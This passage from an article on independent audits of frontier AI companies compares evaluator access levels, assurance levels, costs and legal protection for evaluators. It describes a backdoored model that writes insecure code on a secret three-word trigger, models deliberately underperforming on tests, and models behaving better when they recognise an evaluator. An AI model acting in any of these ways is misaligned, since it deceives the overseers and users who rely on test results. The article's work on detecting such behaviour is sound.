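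Auditors with close access to a company may also come to adopt its views. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with a right to publish and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The evaluators in California's ASSURE Act would face the same risk. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, shares the worry but thinks auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Rotating the evaluators would help but is not enough by itself, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep its auditors honest.

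### What each level of access allows

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outsiders who test models for dangerous abilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts; read the answers and written reasoning; test versions without safeguards | The model's standing instructions, broad topics in its training data, how its safeguards perform, and statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
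| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further on the evaluator's own data; see how likely the model was to choose each token; see how safety filters respond | Detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and change the model's internal calculations; examine the filters directly | Full test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

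Even the lowest level is more than some evaluators have had. Apollo Research and the UK institute got a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

Evaluators with deeper access are less likely to miss a danger. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 9.5 percent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999^100). With AL2, the evaluator can read the probability of each token and calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works only for answers the evaluator thinks to check.

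A little further training on suitable examples may bring out a dangerous ability that a model does not show, either because it has learned to refuse or because it is deliberately performing badly. At AL3, evaluators can also look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's internal calculations. Researchers have found white-box methods useful on models with public weights, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried them on a closed model.

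Each step up in access also adds a security risk. An evaluator with a version that lacks safeguards could use it to plan a cyberattack. The token probabilities available at AL2 can reveal details of the model's size and design, and the records of successful attacks at that level would help criminals if they leaked. White-box access might let someone reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and logging what they do. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

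### A conclusion that black-box tests cannot support

Suppose a developer claims that its model has no backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase. But a dishonest employee has tampered with the training data so that the model writes code with a security hole whenever a request contains a certain sequence of three unrelated words.

If an evaluator with black-box access sends a model 100,000 ordinary programming requests and finds no deliberate security holes in its code, that is strong statistical evidence about ordinary use. With no failures in n random trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which here is 0.003 percent.

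But the employee will not send a random request. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000^3, or 1.25 × 10^14, three-word sequences. Trying them all at a million requests a day would take about 340,000 years, or about 340 years if each request contained a thousand sequences. The evaluator can honestly report that the model behaved well on 100,000 ordinary requests, but cannot rule out a backdoor.

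Charnock and colleagues consider backdoors very hard to find with black-box access alone, and say that more time or a complete copy of the training data would hardly help. White-box access improves the odds because the evaluator can search the model's internal calculations for unusual responses. It does not guarantee success, so a careful evaluator would still report what the search covered.

### How sure an auditor can be

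Charnock's levels describe access for testing a model. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of a whole company. Each level describes how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor relies on | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (AAL-1) | Weeks to a few months | Black-box tests and, largely, the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
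| Moderate (AAL-2) | Months | Internal records, interviews and repeats of some company tests | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High (AAL-3) | Several years | Access to all models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very elaborate deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high (AAL-4) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

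The developer in the earlier example scored 20 percent in its hacking tests with one attempt per task and 89 percent with ten, and reported only the lower figure. An auditor at the limited level might find the higher figure in its own tests, but would probably not learn that the developer already knew about it. At the moderate level, the auditor reads samples of the test logs and should find both results. If the developer had deleted the logs and coached its staff, the auditor would probably need the high level to find out.

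Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as the minimum for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought high assurance might be ready in early 2027 and very high assurance in late 2027, if investment began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in more auditing.

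Independence, secure access and their levels are three of the eight conditions they set for a sound system of audits. The other five are that audits should cover a wide range of risks, examine the whole company, stay up to date, use rigorous methods and report their results clearly.

Looking at the whole company matters because an audit can assess one product correctly and still misjudge the overall danger. A developer's public chatbot may have excellent safeguards while a more capable internal model has few, as OpenAI's agents showed in July. Two products that are safe alone can be dangerous when a user combines them. Protecting the public service well also doesn't help if a thief can copy the weights from a research server.

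Keeping an audit up to date is at least as hard. If an auditor finds in March that a filter blocks 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons, and the developer loosens the filter in April because it was blocking biology students, the March finding no longer describes the product. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the model version and settings it depends on, and to expire when these change materially.

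### Missing standards and scarce auditors

Critics of early audit requirements can point to the lack of agreement on what to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which sees benefits in outside assessment, concedes that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes work on AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

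This is a good objection to asking auditors whether a model is safe, but a weaker one to asking whether a company ran the tests it described on the version it released. Brundage and colleagues would fix the general aims of an audit and let the methods change, since a detailed rulebook would soon be out of date and companies would learn to satisfy its wording. The AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, already recommends a basic standard, AEF-1, that covers matters such as access, payment and conflicts of interest. Gujarat had exact legal limits and still got false audits, so it would be a mistake to wait for perfect standards before dealing with auditors' incentives.

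Auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Chiodo writes that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team.

For moderate assurance, though, the number of auditors needed looks manageable. If eight developers each needed ten auditors for four months a year, that would be 320 months of work, or about 27 full-time jobs. Finding the right mix of skills is harder, since a specialist in biological weapons cannot stand in for one in computer security. Audit firms could hire specialists as subcontractors and train academic researchers. The European think tank interface wants governments to pay for some of this through grants and competitions, and to expand their own capacity to test models.

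### Secrets, cost and delay

Leaks are a real danger, but companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers, often by giving a small team access in a closed room or on a monitored computer. An AI audit can also divide sensitive material among several auditors so that none of them has all of it. New software may eventually let auditors run tests without seeing the model's details, and without the developer seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this, but only on a small system.

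Secrecy is harder to manage when audit findings are published. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to redact gives up too much, but publishing instructions for defeating a safeguard would be worse than redacting them. It would be better to let someone other than the developer settle disputes. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration, and want the auditor to state publicly whether the company's summary is fair.

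A limited audit at the top of the price range would cost $600,000, or 0.6 percent of a $100 million training run. A frontier developer could afford that, but it could stop a small start-up from releasing a product, so there is good reason to exempt small companies.

Delay is a stronger objection to tests before release. Twenty business days is a long time in this industry, and the developer may change the model while the evaluators are testing it. Deeper access can save some of that time, because evaluators who can see token probabilities need fewer attempts to get a precise estimate. Developers can also reserve full tests for large advances, much as the EU code does with its exemption for similarly safe models.

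### False reassurance

A weak audit can make people trust a company more than they should. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, explains that some outside assessments serve mainly to give developers extra expertise or capacity, and less to check safety claims. This work is useful, but a reader who sees "tested by independent experts" in a press release may assume the experts checked the company's conclusions.

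Stating the level of assurance should help if people read more than the headline. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body could have a second team repeat part of an audit, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

Neither remedy deals with a model that behaves better when it recognises an evaluator. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person they were talking to, but that this is no longer visible in newer ones. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not suspect a test. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real conversations do not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both tests and samples of real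 conversations, and for now they should not claim too much from good results on tests a model could recognise.

### Protecting evaluators who publish bad news

An evaluator who finds a serious problem may be sued by a company whose share price has fallen, or may lose access to the company's models. Many developers' terms of service forbid attempts to defeat their safeguards, which safety researchers may need to do. A developer can stop such work without suing, by closing the researcher's account.

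Experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protection for outside evaluators, according to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" that would protect evaluators from lawsuits and account closures. To qualify, evaluators would have to test in good faith under published rules, disclose problems responsibly, and not steal or misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise much of this protection in their own terms of service without a new law, as many software companies already do for people who report security flaws.

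Legal protection should cover evaluators who publish honest but unwelcome results, but not those who approve a dangerous model without examining it properly. The near-immunity that the FRONTIER Act would give verification organizations does not distinguish between these cases. Brundage and colleagues warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm, and would make protection depend on following good practice.

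A safe harbour also cannot make a developer rehire an evaluator. A fixed contract of several years that the developer could not end over an unfavourable report would better protect an auditor from the pressure to be rehired. It would also give the auditor time to learn how the company works, at some risk of capture.
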